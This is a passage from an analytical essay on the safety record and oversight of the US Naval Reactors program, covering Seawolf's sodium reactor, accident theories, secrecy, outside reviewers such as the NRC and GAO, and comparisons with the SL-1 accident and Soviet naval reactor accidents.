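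The program is similarly strict about alarms. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 of roughly 800 alarms were active before the accident began, and about 100 more then went off. Operators had to pick out the important ones. A naval plant has alarms only for conditions that need a response, and it doesn't routinely run with any of them uncorrected. The crew must tell the captain about any unexpected alarm they can't clear.

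New designs keep the old arrangement unless a change has a clear benefit, and the laboratories usually write new procedures by marking up old ones. By 2003 the program had developed 27 plant designs for 210 ships, or about one for every eight ships. Gradual changes can still add up. The first core of *Nautilus* cost $4 million and lasted 62,000 miles. The third, used in the same kind of reactor, cost about $3 million and lasted 140,000 miles.

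This makes the safety record harder to interpret. Wide margins protect the crew from a regulator's mistakes as well as their own, so the director could be biased, as the standard objection claims, without any accidents occurring. But Naval Reactors chose those margins itself, and a developer under strong pressure to save money would probably shrink them.

### Seawolf's sodium reactor

The program showed its preference for familiar technology most clearly when it abandoned the sodium-cooled reactor of USS *Seawolf*. Sodium can carry heat at high temperature without the pressure that water needs, and its electromagnetic pumps had no moving parts and used a quarter as much power as the water plant's main pumps. Davis (2017) writes in *Seawolf Tries Sodium* that some people at first thought sodium the better choice. The case for water rested largely on experience. Atomic Insights' *Pressurized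 Water* points out that engineers had built steam and chemical plants for years and had good codes for pressure vessels.

Sodium reacts violently with water, and in the steam generator only thin metal separates the two. Engineers at Knolls used double-walled tubes with mercury between the walls, so that mercury escaping from the gap would reveal a leak. In July 1955 the steam generators of the land-based prototype leaked. The same month, shipbuilders launched *Seawolf*, which was to carry a copy of the plant.

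*Seawolf*'s own plant leaked soon after reaching full power at the dock in August 1956. Rickover told Congress that crews working around the clock took three months to find and fix the leak. Bypassing damaged equipment reduced the ship's speed by about a tenth.

Sodium's radioactivity made repairs slow. By Rickover's figures, sodium became 30,000 times as radioactive as water and lost half its radioactivity every 14.7 hours, while water lost half in about eight seconds. At those rates, sodium would take about nine days to fall to water's initial level of radioactivity, an impractical wait for a crew at sea that needed to reach a broken valve.

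In November 1956 Rickover told the AEC that he would replace *Seawolf*'s sodium-cooled reactor with a water-cooled one. He testified in 1957 that sodium was "too dangerous for a ship." But the Navy didn't take *Seawolf* out of service for the conversion until December 1958. By then the ship had traveled more than 71,000 miles with the sodium-cooled reactor, including a 60-day submerged voyage. Davis reports that nobody had to enter the reactor compartment in that time, so the plant may have been more dependable than Rickover implied.

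A separate regulator that took his testimony seriously would have struggled to approve those voyages. Rickover had reasons to allow them. The Navy had only one other nuclear submarine when *Seawolf* joined the fleet, and the conversion took about 20 months. He may have judged the risk acceptable for one ship but not for a whole fleet. That judgment would be defensible, but under the standard objection, we would also expect it from a regulator who needs ships.

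Dropping sodium was easier than it may look, because both safety and the Navy's other interests favored it. A leak was dangerous and also kept the ship in port. In *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power*, Clare (2026) considers both plants successes and attributes the choice of water to economies of scale as well as sodium's technical problems. *Nautilus* was already running well, so Rickover gave up little by choosing water. He had also been able to build both plants before he chose. A developer with less money or a closer rival might have had to commit to one design before learning how it failed.

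### Two theories of accidents

Researchers have long disagreed about whether good management can prevent disasters in dangerous technologies. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. He thought the danger was greatest in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled.

In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily recognize. Water from a leaking pipe might reach the cable of an unrelated gauge, and the false reading might lead someone to close the wrong valve. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, and people have little chance to intervene. An operator might need ten minutes to understand the false reading, but the damage would occur within two minutes. Extra safety devices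 help only up to a point, because they add parts that can interact too. The political scientist Scott Sagan supported the theory with accounts of close calls involving nuclear weapons.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. Their group spent many hours observing work in nuclear power plants, in air traffic control centers and on aircraft carriers. They concluded that some organizations have far fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. According to high-reliability theory, the reasons are a strong commitment to safety, effective backups, constant learning, and a willingness to let the people on the spot make decisions when something unexpected happens.

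Matthews and colleagues give Naval Reactors as an example of a high-reliability organization. It fits most of the description, although it insists more on written procedures and central technical control than the theory's emphasis on flexibility might suggest. Matthews and colleagues also report that its program managers cannot trade safety for productivity, which would remove much of the conflict of interest below the director.

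The safety record fits Perrow's theory fairly well, although it seems to favor high-reliability theory. NASA's team judged that failures in a naval reactor are less tightly coupled than those in the Space Shuttle or the rest of a submarine, so Perrow would expect the reactor to fail less often. His theory also doesn't predict when an accident will happen. A program averaging one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years would have had a 47 percent chance of no core melts so far (see the earlier table).

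The loss of *Thresher* is better evidence for Perrow. The scram was probably one of three failures that together sank the ship. Seawater also leaked into the engine room at great depth, and the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks was too weak to bring the ship up without propulsion. The crew might have survived just one of these failures.

The Navy's inquiry also found that the builders had treated specifications for the reactor systems as mandatory but many of those for the rest of the submarine as goals. In response, the Navy created SUBSAFE, which set mandatory requirements and audits for the systems that keep water out. *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, had not received all the SUBSAFE upgrades. From then until Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2004, the Navy operated more than 100 nuclear submarines without losing another.

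This is probably the strongest evidence for high-reliability theory in the naval case. The submarines remained complex and tightly coupled, but better rules and equipment apparently made them much safer. The same evidence doesn't support the combined mandate, however, because SUBSAFE separates setting requirements from delivering ships.

### Publicity, war plans and late ships

Naval Reactors sells nothing, but it has always had to persuade the Navy and Congress that nuclear ships are worth buying. In 1953 Rickover's engineers planned to run the *Nautilus* prototype at full power for 48 hours. He extended the run to 96 hours, over their strenuous objections, to simulate an Atlantic crossing. Yang quotes him as saying that the run would show people "this thing is real." It went well, but Rickover had decided that the run was safe while also wanting the publicity from it.

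He chose differently in September 1954, when a steam pipe burst during tests aboard *Nautilus*. The shipyard had used pipe normally meant for handrails. Rickover had thousands of feet of piping torn out and replaced, although the ship was on a very tight schedule. The two decisions suggest he was tougher on a defect he could see than on a risk he thought his plant could handle.

Today the heaviest pressure comes from the Navy's plans for nuclear war. The Columbia-class submarines will carry nuclear missiles and replace ships nearing the end of their lives, so the Navy can't easily postpone the first patrol, planned for 2031. The first boat, *District of Columbia*, was originally due in 2027. In 2025 officials thought delivery might slip to 2029, but they are now aiming for 2028, according to UA.News' *Pentagon says delivery of first Columbia submarine in 2028 is achievable*. If the patrol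 date stays fixed, a late delivery leaves less time for trials and training. Delivery in 2027 would have left about four years before the first patrol, and delivery in 2029 would leave two.

Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs submarine programs at the Pentagon, said in April 2026 that the Navy should not meet the 2028 delivery date at a long-term cost to the program. That is the right attitude, though he was not speaking about reactor safety in particular and does not run Naval Reactors. By November he was more confident, but Defense Daily's *Delivering First Columbia-class Sub By 2028 Still Hard But More Achievable* reported that he still expected difficulty. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) reported that work rates on the boat had more than doubled. The faster pace gives inspectors more to check in less time, though it need not make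 the work worse.

Submarine repairs have been late for much longer. The GAO found that public shipyards finished only 11 percent of major maintenance periods on schedule from fiscal 2016 through 2025. The 15,000 days lost equal about four submarines sitting idle for all ten years. USS *Connecticut*, which struck an underwater mountain in 2021, was supposed to leave the shipyard in September 2025, but SlashGear's *Damaged Nuclear Sub Dashes US Navy Hopes For A 2026 Return* reports that the date has slipped to summer 2027.

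Delays have recently fallen. Gaucher said in November that they were down more than 40 percent in fiscal 2026, but The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* noted that two outlets had reported different figures. Breaking Defense reported a drop from about 1,400 days to 780, or 44 percent, which fits his claim better than the drop Naval News reported, from 800 to about 500, or 38 percent. Gaucher credited much of the improvement to earlier spending on spare parts. That is mildly reassuring, because a shipyard that gets its parts sooner can finish sooner without skipping work.

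The reported causes of the late ships are mostly shortages of parts and workers, and there is no public evidence that reactor standards delayed them. The delays therefore don't show that the Navy would rather miss a date than relax its standards, as defenders of Naval Reactors might argue. Critics also lack good evidence that it relaxes standards to meet a schedule. If Naval Reactors dropped a requirement to save a month, the details would probably be classified, and outsiders would only see a ship that sailed closer to schedule.

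### The price of caution

The Energy Department's budget request for Naval Reactors comes to about $25 million a year for each plant the office plans to support, not counting the Navy's own spending. That money covers new technology and facilities as well as safety.

Critics charge that the office overdesigns its reactors, and its incentives make this plausible. It would get much of the blame for an accident and little credit for a cheaper plant, and its main contractors have little to gain from saving money. Matthews and colleagues wrote, as praise, that being "too" safe is not an issue for its managers, but a critic could cite the same line as evidence of overdesign. Some precautions must cost more than they are worth, but outsiders can't tell which because most of the technical requirements are classified.

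The Navy has sometimes found nuclear power too expensive. It retired all nine of its nuclear-powered cruisers by the end of the 1990s, largely to save money, but kept nuclear power in submarines and large carriers, where the advantages are greater. So the Navy, as the single customer, can put some limit on what the office charges for safety, but only where it has a good substitute for nuclear power.

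The other common complaint is slow innovation. The military history blog Naval Gazing (2021) claims that until 1982 any mention of another type of reactor provoked outbursts, and that no alternative has made much progress since. Atomic Insights' *Letter from the Editor* offers a respectable defense of this approach, arguing that Rickover succeeded partly by sticking to his decisions. It contrasts his program with the government's failed attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which suffered from expensive changes of direction.

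Still, a different reactor might have been safer as well as cheaper. Naval Reactors asks for a clear benefit before it changes a design, but often it could find that benefit only by building the alternative and running it for years, as it did with *Seawolf*. It will have fewer chances to do this now that the Navy has delayed production of its next attack submarine until the 2040s.

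## Explanation four: secrecy, and the outside checks behind it

Naval Reactors rarely has to defend a technical decision in public, because most outsiders can't see the requirements behind it. The secrecy is mainly meant to protect military information, but it may also help safety. A director who isn't worried about headlines or lawsuits can more easily admit that a part was a mistake and pay to replace it. But he could also hide the mistake and leave the part in place. His choice may depend on who outside the office could find out and what they could do about it.

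### What the office withholds and what it publishes

GAO (1991) found two main secrecy labels in use at the program's laboratories and training reactors. "Confidential restricted data" goes only to people with security clearances who need it for their work, and the office has to account for every document. Staff can't give "NOFORN" material to the public, or to foreign governments without Naval Reactors' approval, but they may keep it in an ordinary locked cabinet.

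A broader legal category, naval nuclear propulsion information, also covers unclassified material. It includes information about the design, testing, operation, repair and administration of the plants. Releasing it to the public violates the Atomic Energy Act and other laws. The office can therefore withhold a document that contains no military secret in the ordinary sense.

Outsiders generally can't read the detailed technical requirements, the safety analyses or the reports on individual incidents. They can read budget requests, directors' testimony and the yearly figures on doses and releases, which the program has also sent to the chairman of the NRC. The dose figures show only that nothing very bad has happened yet. A safety analysis would be more useful for judging a reactor than any of these public documents, because it sets out which accidents the designers considered, what they assumed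 about the operators and how much margin they left.

### How secrecy could help

Secrecy may encourage engineers and operators to report faults. By July 1990, the program's nine land-based prototypes had run for about 247 reactor-years, and their staff had written more than 12,000 incident reports, or nearly one a week for each reactor. One classified report described a mild electric shock that an employee got from a vending machine. If every report went to the local newspaper, the staff would probably write fewer or vaguer ones.

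People reported a great deal under secrecy, but the number of reports doesn't show that they would have reported less without it. Civilian plants send event reports to the NRC, which publishes them. American pilots can report their own errors to a confidential NASA system, which removes identifying details before releasing the reports. Most of the benefit of secrecy may come from protecting the person who reports a mistake, which doesn't require hiding the mistake.

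Secrecy also shields design decisions from some lobbying and litigation. Opponents of a civilian reactor can contest its license at a hearing and then in court, so an owner who admits a weakness may help them shut it down. Naval engineers can write frankly about a weak part without worrying about how a lawyer would use the memo. But some outside objections are correct, and secrecy keeps those out too. It also doesn't stop all lobbying, since shipyards and suppliers can still appeal to members of Congress.

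The best reason for secrecy is to keep submarines hard to find, which has little to do with reactor safety. An enemy who knew how much power a submarine's reactor could produce, or how much noise its pumps made, could hunt it more easily. The program's deputy director told GAO's auditors that classification was meant to protect the Navy's technical lead, preserve its freedom to operate in foreign waters and limit the spread of nuclear technology.

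Foreign governments admit the ships to their ports on the assurance that crews follow the same safe practices there as at home. Those governments would presumably like more information, but an office that depends on their confidence has a motive to withhold anything that might weaken it.

Secrecy alone can't explain much of Naval Reactors' safety record, because the Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had several reactor accidents.

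### What secrecy costs

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find an error. If the two laboratories and headquarters share a wrong assumption about how a metal ages, a university researcher who could correct it will never see the calculation. The office reduces this risk by following outside work closely. From January 1988 to August 1990, Bettis checked 360 NRC documents about problems with civilian components and found 30 relevant to its own reactors.

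Much less information can flow from the naval program to civilian plants. If a pump failed at a naval prototype, the owner of a civilian plant with a similar pump might never hear of it. This doesn't make naval reactors more dangerous, so their safety record wouldn't reflect it, but it keeps everyone else from learning from the Navy's failures.

Overclassification also makes the record harder to audit. GAO's auditors read thousands of classified documents and questioned the classification of 11. The program's classifiers agreed that six should not have been classified and downgraded two more to NOFORN. The auditors didn't draw a random sample, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

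The classification mistakes looked more like excessive caution than a cover-up. One classified report described how high winds had moved an unsecured crane ten feet, but the auditors found unclassified documents that described asbestos problems, chemical spills and radioactive contamination. An office trying to hide its failures would have classified those first. Even so, the auditors thought the program's inability to discuss its work had contributed to public suspicion, especially around Knolls.

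Secrecy about naval fuel raises a separate problem because the fuel contains uranium enriched enough for weapons. Other countries that want nuclear submarines could cite American practice as a reason to keep inspectors away from their own fuel. In recommendations published by BASIC (2015), an expert task force asked the United States and Britain to study whether a system of transparency and safeguards for naval fuel was feasible.

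### How the office polices itself

Most of the checking is internal. Contractors audit themselves, field offices audit the contractors, and headquarters audits the sites. From January 1988 to November 1990, headquarters did 28 formal audits at the laboratories and prototypes, with teams of four to 20 senior people. Once a quarter, field staff at Knolls also watched each prototype for 36 continuous hours.

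A 1986 asbestos case shows how this works when something goes wrong. Over three months, Navy personnel directed by Knolls removed asbestos at the Kesselring site in New York, and asbestos levels in the air exceeded federal exposure limits. Five Naval Reactors representatives investigated, blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work, and called for new controls and better training. Six months after their report, an assessment found the new program effective.

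The investigators were candid about Knolls, and the laboratory seems to have made real changes, though it did the follow-up assessment itself. Naval Reactors' Pittsburgh field office decided that Bettis didn't need a new review, because the office had already looked at asbestos controls there that year. Both decisions may have been right. But a Naval Reactors field office was overseeing Knolls during the three months of exposures, and the findings GAO reports are about the contractor. Naval Reactors is good at criticizing the people below headquarters, but this case doesn't show how well it criticizes headquarters.

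### Who can look in from outside

Several outside bodies have some role, but their powers differ greatly.

| Outside body | What it can do | Can it stop a naval reactor on safety grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Review designs and major changes when Naval Reactors asks | No |
| Congress | Pass laws, withhold money, call witnesses and request audits | Only by passing a law or cutting off money |
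| GAO and the Energy Department's inspector general | Examine records, interview staff and publish findings | No |
| EPA and state environmental agencies | Inspect sites and enforce rules on air, water and chemical waste | No |
| State of Idaho | Ask a court to enforce limits on spent fuel | No, but it can get fuel shipments stopped |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nothing, because naval propulsion is outside its remit | No |

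#### The NRC and its advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a group of outside experts that has had a legal duty since 1957 to advise on reactor hazards. It first advised the Atomic Energy Commission and now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its work is unusually open for a body that deals with nuclear technology. The NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985) contains more than 1,000 reports in six volumes.

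The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explained its role in military reactors in a 1966 letter to the AEC's chairman, *Review of "Section 91.b." Reactors*. A 1961 presidential directive seemed to give the Defense Department the main responsibility for these reactors' safety. But it also told the AEC to help find and solve safety problems "as a matter of responsibility", and required the department to get the AEC's comment or concurrence on safety standards.

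The committee thought the naval program complied. Rickover's naval division at the AEC was responsible for operation, while the AEC's regulatory staff reviewed nuclear safety and port visits. The committee had trouble identifying who was responsible for reviewing the safety of Army and Air Force reactors. So in 1966 the naval program had the clearest outside review of any military reactor program, although the reviewers and the developers worked for the same commission.

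The committee wanted the AEC to have clear responsibility for reviewing the safety of all military reactors, except where military considerations had to prevail. But when Congress split the AEC, it moved the regulatory staff to the NRC and placed the naval branch with the developers. By 1991 GAO described Naval Reactors as exempt from NRC review and the NRC's work on its designs as voluntary. The 1961 directive had at least partly required such review, but apparently it was no longer mandatory.

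That courtesy has led to changes in at least one reactor. The NRC was concerned that a prototype didn't meet certain criteria for radiation releases in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered modifications to resolve the concern. GAO doesn't name the prototype or describe the work, presumably because of secrecy. This is still decent evidence that the reviewers look for real problems and that the office sometimes does what they ask.

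In another case, the NRC accepted a departure from the usual standard. The siting rules for civilian reactors assume an accident that releases 15 percent of the fission products. At one prototype reactor in Idaho, such an accident would have exposed people at the site boundary to more than the permitted dose. The NRC concluded that the site met the intent of the rule, because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate. That seems reasonable for a reactor in the desert, and it shows that the reviewers used judgment, which weakens the argument that an outside regulator would apply rules mechanically.

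GAO says Naval Reactors acted on "certain" comments from the NRC, which suggests that it didn't act on all of them. No public source shows how many it rejected or whether those were trivial.

#### Congress as patron and overseer

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more power over nuclear matters than any congressional committee has today. It existed from 1946 to 1977, with members from both houses, and the law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed." It was willing to ask about disasters, and held hearings on the loss of *Thresher*.

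It also belonged to the Congress that kept Rickover in his job. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, Congress was the real source of his power, and he was always deferential to its members, as he never was to the Navy or industry. In 1953, when the Navy had passed him over for promotion and he faced forced retirement, the Senate withheld its routine approval of the Navy's list of new admirals. The secretary of the Navy then ordered a special selection board, and Rickover was promoted.

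A patron can be a good overseer if it cares about results. Members of Congress who had staked their reputations on Rickover had reason to worry about an accident, but also to accept his version of events. After Three Mile Island, a House subcommittee asked Rickover what others could learn from him.

The armed services and appropriations committees now divide the oversight. They can refuse money for a reactor, but they don't approve its design, and few members could judge a cooling calculation. They tend to ask about costs. For example, GAO's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* (1992), an audit of nuclear shipyards required by law, dealt with accounting and plans for waste disposal.

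Congress may still be the strongest outside check, because the director needs its money every year. He would struggle to explain to its committees why he had ignored a serious NRC warning, but only if somebody had told them about it.

#### Environmental regulators and Idaho

Environmental agencies have legal authority over parts of the program. From January 1988 to the summer of 1990, federal and state inspectors visited the laboratories and prototype sites at most 41 times. They reported two deficiencies at Knolls and its Kesselring site, a violation at the Windsor site in Connecticut, and groundwater pollution at Bettis. Pennsylvania issued a formal notice of violation for the Bettis pollution, which came from old waste disposal.

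These visits were far fewer than the 919 formal audits that Naval Reactors' field offices conducted over three years. Unlike the auditors, the inspectors dealt mainly with landfills, drains and emissions, so a reactor with a dangerous flaw in its control rods could pass every inspection.

Idaho has used stronger measures. In 1993 a federal judge stopped shipments of spent fuel to the state until the government finished an environmental study. The Navy sends its spent fuel there, so the order threatened to disrupt its shipyards. A 1995 settlement let shipments resume within limits and required the fuel to leave Idaho by 2035. A 2008 amendment lets the Navy keep a limited amount there after that date.

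The Idaho agreement is the clearest case of an outsider with power over the program. The Navy needed the state's cooperation, and a court could enforce the terms. The agreement also shows that outsiders can set binding limits despite the secrecy, since Idaho could count shipments without knowing how the reactors worked. But it covers only where the fuel goes after it leaves a ship, not whether the reactor was safe to run.

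#### The safety board's missing jurisdiction

In the 1980s, the Energy Department's weapons plants were in much worse shape than its naval laboratories. GAO (1987) told the Senate that it had issued more than 20 reports on unresolved safety and environmental problems in the defense complex. GAO had been recommending independent outside oversight of those facilities since 1981, according to its *Attention to Health and Safety Needed at Pantex* (1991), which discussed a weapons plant with persistent problems.

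Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 but excluded naval propulsion from its oversight. The board advises on the weapons plants without regulating them, and the secretary of energy has to accept or reject its recommendations publicly. That duty gives the board much of its influence, and Naval Reactors has no equivalent duty toward the NRC.

The exclusion is easy to defend on the record, since the board had more urgent problems. The board has also read the program's annual reports, and several of its members and staff once worked for the program. They would be well qualified to judge Naval Reactors, but perhaps not very inclined to doubt it.

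A good reputation can also spare an office from review. After the loss of *Columbia*, NNSA (2004) reviewed its own safety practices but left out Naval Reactors because of its "already established and recognized strong safety program." The reviewers warned that giving the same managers control of cost, schedule and technical requirements creates a potential conflict of interest. Naval Reactors would have been a useful test of that warning because it combines these powers at the top more completely than almost any other government office.

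### The 1991 study

The most thorough public examination of Naval Reactors began with complaints. GAO (1980) had already analyzed 17 allegations by two former instructors at the Windsor training reactor, who said that valves leaked radioactive water and steam, workers were exposed to asbestos dust and frequent malfunctions shut the reactor down. In August 1989, after new allegations of excessive radiation doses, unsafe reactor design, asbestos and careless waste disposal at Knolls, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked GAO for a much broader study.

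The auditors worked from January 1990 to February 1991 and reported that they had full access to the program's information. They visited both laboratories and all three prototype sites. To hear from critics, they wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting them to get in touch outside working hours, and talked with two advocacy groups and a former chairman of the NRC.

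The auditors read more than 1,700 of the more than 12,000 incident reports from the prototypes. These included every report since January 1988 and every one since 1983 that the program had rated slightly more significant than the rest. None of the reports they read described damage to the fuel. They also checked a sample of cases and confirmed that the program tracked deficiencies from audits until someone corrected them.

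Overall, the auditors found no basis for the claims that conditions were unsafe, and they judged the reactors' safety measures consistent with the requirements for commercial plants. Naval Reactors was stricter than the NRC in some respects. For example, a shift supervisor at a prototype needed a technical degree and five or more years of training, while the NRC required a high school diploma and four years of experience and training. GAO had criticized the department for a decade, but in testimony that April, GAO (1991) called Naval Reactors "a positive program in DOE."

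They did find problems, including the asbestos exposures of 1986 and chemicals that old dumping had left in the groundwater at both laboratories. The auditors looked at 16 incidents at Bettis in which workers might have taken in radioactive material, and none had. But in five of these, Naval Reactors had found that the workers' external doses could have been higher than first reported, and had raised the recorded figures. The auditors made no recommendations.

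The study's biggest limit is that it didn't cover ships. The seven prototypes then operating had less combined power than a typical commercial reactor and seldom ran at full power during training. By the rule of three, the 247 accident-free reactor-years of all nine prototypes would rule out only accident rates above about one per 80 reactor-years. That bound is far weaker than the one for the whole fleet, so the study's value lies in what the auditors saw of the program's methods.

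They could also have missed something in the reports they didn't read. If five of the 12,000 reports were serious and they had chosen 1,700 at random, they would have had a 47 percent chance of missing all five. If ten were serious, the chance of missing all ten would have been 22 percent. Their odds were better than that because they looked for important reports, but they relied partly on the program's own ratings to select them. Even reading every report would not have revealed an event that nobody had written down.

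The auditors had limited technical resources as well. The report lists nine major contributors, including one nuclear engineer, who reviewed the reactor designs. When an employee told the auditors that an area at Knolls was contaminated, they surveyed it with instruments that Knolls provided. They found some contamination, but well below the level that required warning signs, and learned that Knolls had already cleaned up the worst of it. Knolls probably didn't tamper with the instruments, but the survey would have been more convincing if the auditors had brought their own.

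### A complaint in 2015

A similar complaint led to a smaller audit 25 years later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016). An employee alleged that the program lacked adequate safety documents for some facilities, hadn't kept existing ones up to date and had ignored the department's rules when it modified facilities. The auditors partly substantiated the allegation about outdated documents and rejected the other two. They saw nothing to indicate that the program's safety policies were inadequate.

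The department's nuclear safety rule doesn't apply to Naval Reactors, but in 2011 the program compared its practices with the rule and concluded that it was at least as safe as a facility that followed the rule word for word. It also identified several major differences that deserved more study. By 2016 it had dealt with two of them. The three still open concerned how it organized safety documents and handled safety questions from employees.

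The employee raised similar concerns internally in May 2015 and resigned in July. Program officials said the employee had agreed that their planned response was sufficient. They then postponed the response until 2017 because of "higher Program priorities." The response included re-examining the program's safety assessments, which estimated the public's exposure at the site boundary but lacked the more thorough analysis of consequences within the site that a department standard called for.

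The program checked itself honestly enough to find these gaps, but nobody could make it close them. The auditors could only suggest that it finish its plan. The gaps were probably not dangerous, since most concerned paperwork and the program had other protections. But six years is a long time to leave them open, and an outside regulator could have set a deadline.

Like the 1991 study, this audit covered laboratories and land-based facilities. In 1980, 1989 and 2015, outsiders looked closely because someone who had worked inside the program complained. A sailor on a submarine could also complain, but auditors would find it harder to inspect the submarine.

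### Whether advice is enough

"Self-regulating" fairly describes how Naval Reactors handles reactor safety. The director decides whether a design is safe enough and whether a new ship's reactor may start, and no independent regulator can overrule him. The term is wrong for chemical waste and misleading for spent fuel, where states and courts have forced the program to act. It also makes the office sound more isolated than it is, because the NRC has looked at its designs and found at least one fault worth fixing.

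The NRC's reviewers are independent in that they don't work for the director and can tell him he is wrong. But he decides when to ask for a review, and classification keeps them from taking a disagreement to the public. Someone with the right clearance could still tell a congressional committee, and that possibility may be enough to make the director take the reviewers seriously.

A high rate of acceptance would be only mildly reassuring unless outsiders also knew which findings the director had rejected. If the reviewers found ten real flaws and he fixed nine, advice would appear to work almost as well as a veto. But the finding he is most likely to reject is the one whose repair would delay an important ship by a year, and that is where he would be biased, according to the standard objection.

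The office could publish the number of recommendations it has rejected, and perhaps the general subject of each, without helping an enemy find a submarine. The public would learn more about the NRC's influence from this than from the one modified prototype.

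## What other combined and separated nuclear programs show

The director of Naval Reactors can reject an outside reviewer's finding, and the public can't tell how often he does. Other nuclear programs give some idea of how dangerous that is. Several governments have made one organization responsible for both development and safety, and several have split them. The programs differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of that choice. The US Army's program comes closest, since its reactors belonged to the same commission as Rickover's.

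### The Army's SL-1 reactor

SL-1, at the AEC's testing station in Idaho, was the prototype of a plant meant to heat and power remote military sites, such as radar stations near the Arctic Circle. The branch responsible for Army reactors and Rickover's branch both belonged to the AEC's Division of Reactor Development. In both programs, the AEC developed the reactors, judged their safety and hired companies for much of the work, while military crews operated the reactors.

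On January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reattaching SL-1's control rods to their drives after an eleven-day shutdown. The central rod came up much too far, and the chain reaction grew out of control. Power reached nearly 20 gigawatts in four milliseconds, according to the *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report* from the Energy Department's technical information office. That was more than 6,000 times the design power of 3 megawatts. A steam explosion followed, all three men died, and about 1,100 curies of fission products escaped into the air.

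Investigators never established why the rod moved. In *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the Atomic Energy Commission's own board of inquiry thought the least implausible explanation was that the rod had stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard on it. The rod would have had to rise about 20 inches, nearly as fast as a person could lift it.

The reactor was already in poor condition. Its designers had attached strips containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the fuel. Some of the boron had come off, so a smaller movement of the control rods could start the chain reaction. Other strips had bowed and may have been squeezing the channels the rods moved in. Rods had stuck many times. A study of the missing boron had recommended that the reactor keep operating and that routine fuel inspections end. The investigators thought that a prudent operator would have stopped for a thorough review.

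Both the contractor (Combustion Engineering) and the AEC's operating staff knew about all these problems. The investigators traced responsibility from the contractor through the AEC's Idaho office and then the Division of Reactor Development to the AEC's general manager. A separate inspection division was supposed to check that the others were doing their appraisals. With so many people responsible, nobody had a clear duty to keep asking whether the reactor was still safe.

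The AEC's licensing staff and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the original design. They had no assigned role after that, although the Idaho office was supposed to consult the licensing staff about any significant change. In late 1960 the office refused to let the power rise to 8.5 megawatts but allowed 4.7, which was 57 percent above the design power. Because the people running the program judged that this wasn't a significant change, they decided they didn't need to consult the licensing staff.

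SL-1 is good evidence for Rickover's view that when several people share responsibility, nobody is responsible. The Atomic Energy Commission investigators suggested that the contractor and the military crew together may have been less effective than a single organization. But they also thought that routine audits by people outside the operating organization might have led to more caution, which supports Rickover's critics.

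Training probably mattered too. The crew could handle routine shifts but had studied less reactor physics than plant operators normally do. Their written procedure for the rods listed the mechanical steps, without a clear warning of what could happen if someone lifted a rod too far. Nobody was in the control room watching the instruments. A naval crew of the time would presumably have understood the danger better. The design also left little room for error, since moving one rod could start the reactor, which a sound design would prevent.

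An AEC commissioner told Congress that future designs would not allow a single rod to start the reaction. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024), the AEC surveyed all 47 licensed reactors in the country and changed some of their licenses. At its Idaho site, two-page procedures grew into thick books, and some reactors stayed shut for two years while committees reviewed them. So an agency that both developed and regulated reactors could be strict with itself, at least after an accident that killed three people.

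SL-1 is weak statistical evidence. The Army's reactors, about eight of them, ran for about 60 reactor-years in total. Even a program with a true rate of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years would have had about a 6 percent chance of an accident in that time. Historians also write about the Army program largely because it had an accident.

### The Soviet Navy's accidents

The Soviet Navy ran enough reactors to compare its program with the American one. State design bureaus and ministries supplied the reactors, and as far as outsiders know, nobody beyond the military and the defense industry could keep an unsafe submarine in port. The Soviet state therefore both developed the reactors and regulated their safety, but no single office like Rickover's was responsible for the result.

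The best public estimate of reactor-years comes from *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (1996), by the Danish physicist Ølgaard. He reviewed reports of 61 events, discarded those he found trivial, duplicated or not credible, and estimated how long each country's ship reactors had been in service up to 1994. The last column below applies the rule of three to the fleets with no accidents.

| Fleet | Reactor-years to 1994 | Nuclear events | Rate per reactor-year |
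|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 7,700 | 16 | One in 480 |
| United States | 3,600 | 0 | Below one in 1,200 |
| Britain and France | 500 | 0 | Below one in 170 |

If American reactors had failed at the Soviet rate, the chance of no nuclear events in 3,600 reactor-years would have been about 0.06 percent. The 3,600 figure is probably too low, judging by the program's later figures, and a higher total would make that chance even smaller.

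The 16 events include an accident on the civilian icebreaker *Lenin*, two reactor accidents with no known details, and three cases in which liquid-metal coolant froze. Excluding the frozen coolant and the two accidents without details leaves 11, or one in 700 reactor-years. Even at that rate, the American record would have had only a 0.6 percent chance of occurring. Ølgaard warned that the US Navy may simply have been better at avoiding publicity. But it would have had to hide about five accidents to match even the lower Soviet rate, which seems very unlikely for a program that sends its spent fuel to Idaho for examination. Ølgaard could also match his Soviet list fairly well with the damaged reactors that the Soviet Navy had dumped at sea or left in laid-up submarines.

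A later and broader list in *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants for Marine Applications* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) covers 110 incidents on Soviet and Russian nuclear ships, some of them minor, in which 415 people died. Fires and explosions accounted for 326 of the deaths. The list includes six losses of coolant that damaged fuel and five runaway chain reactions.

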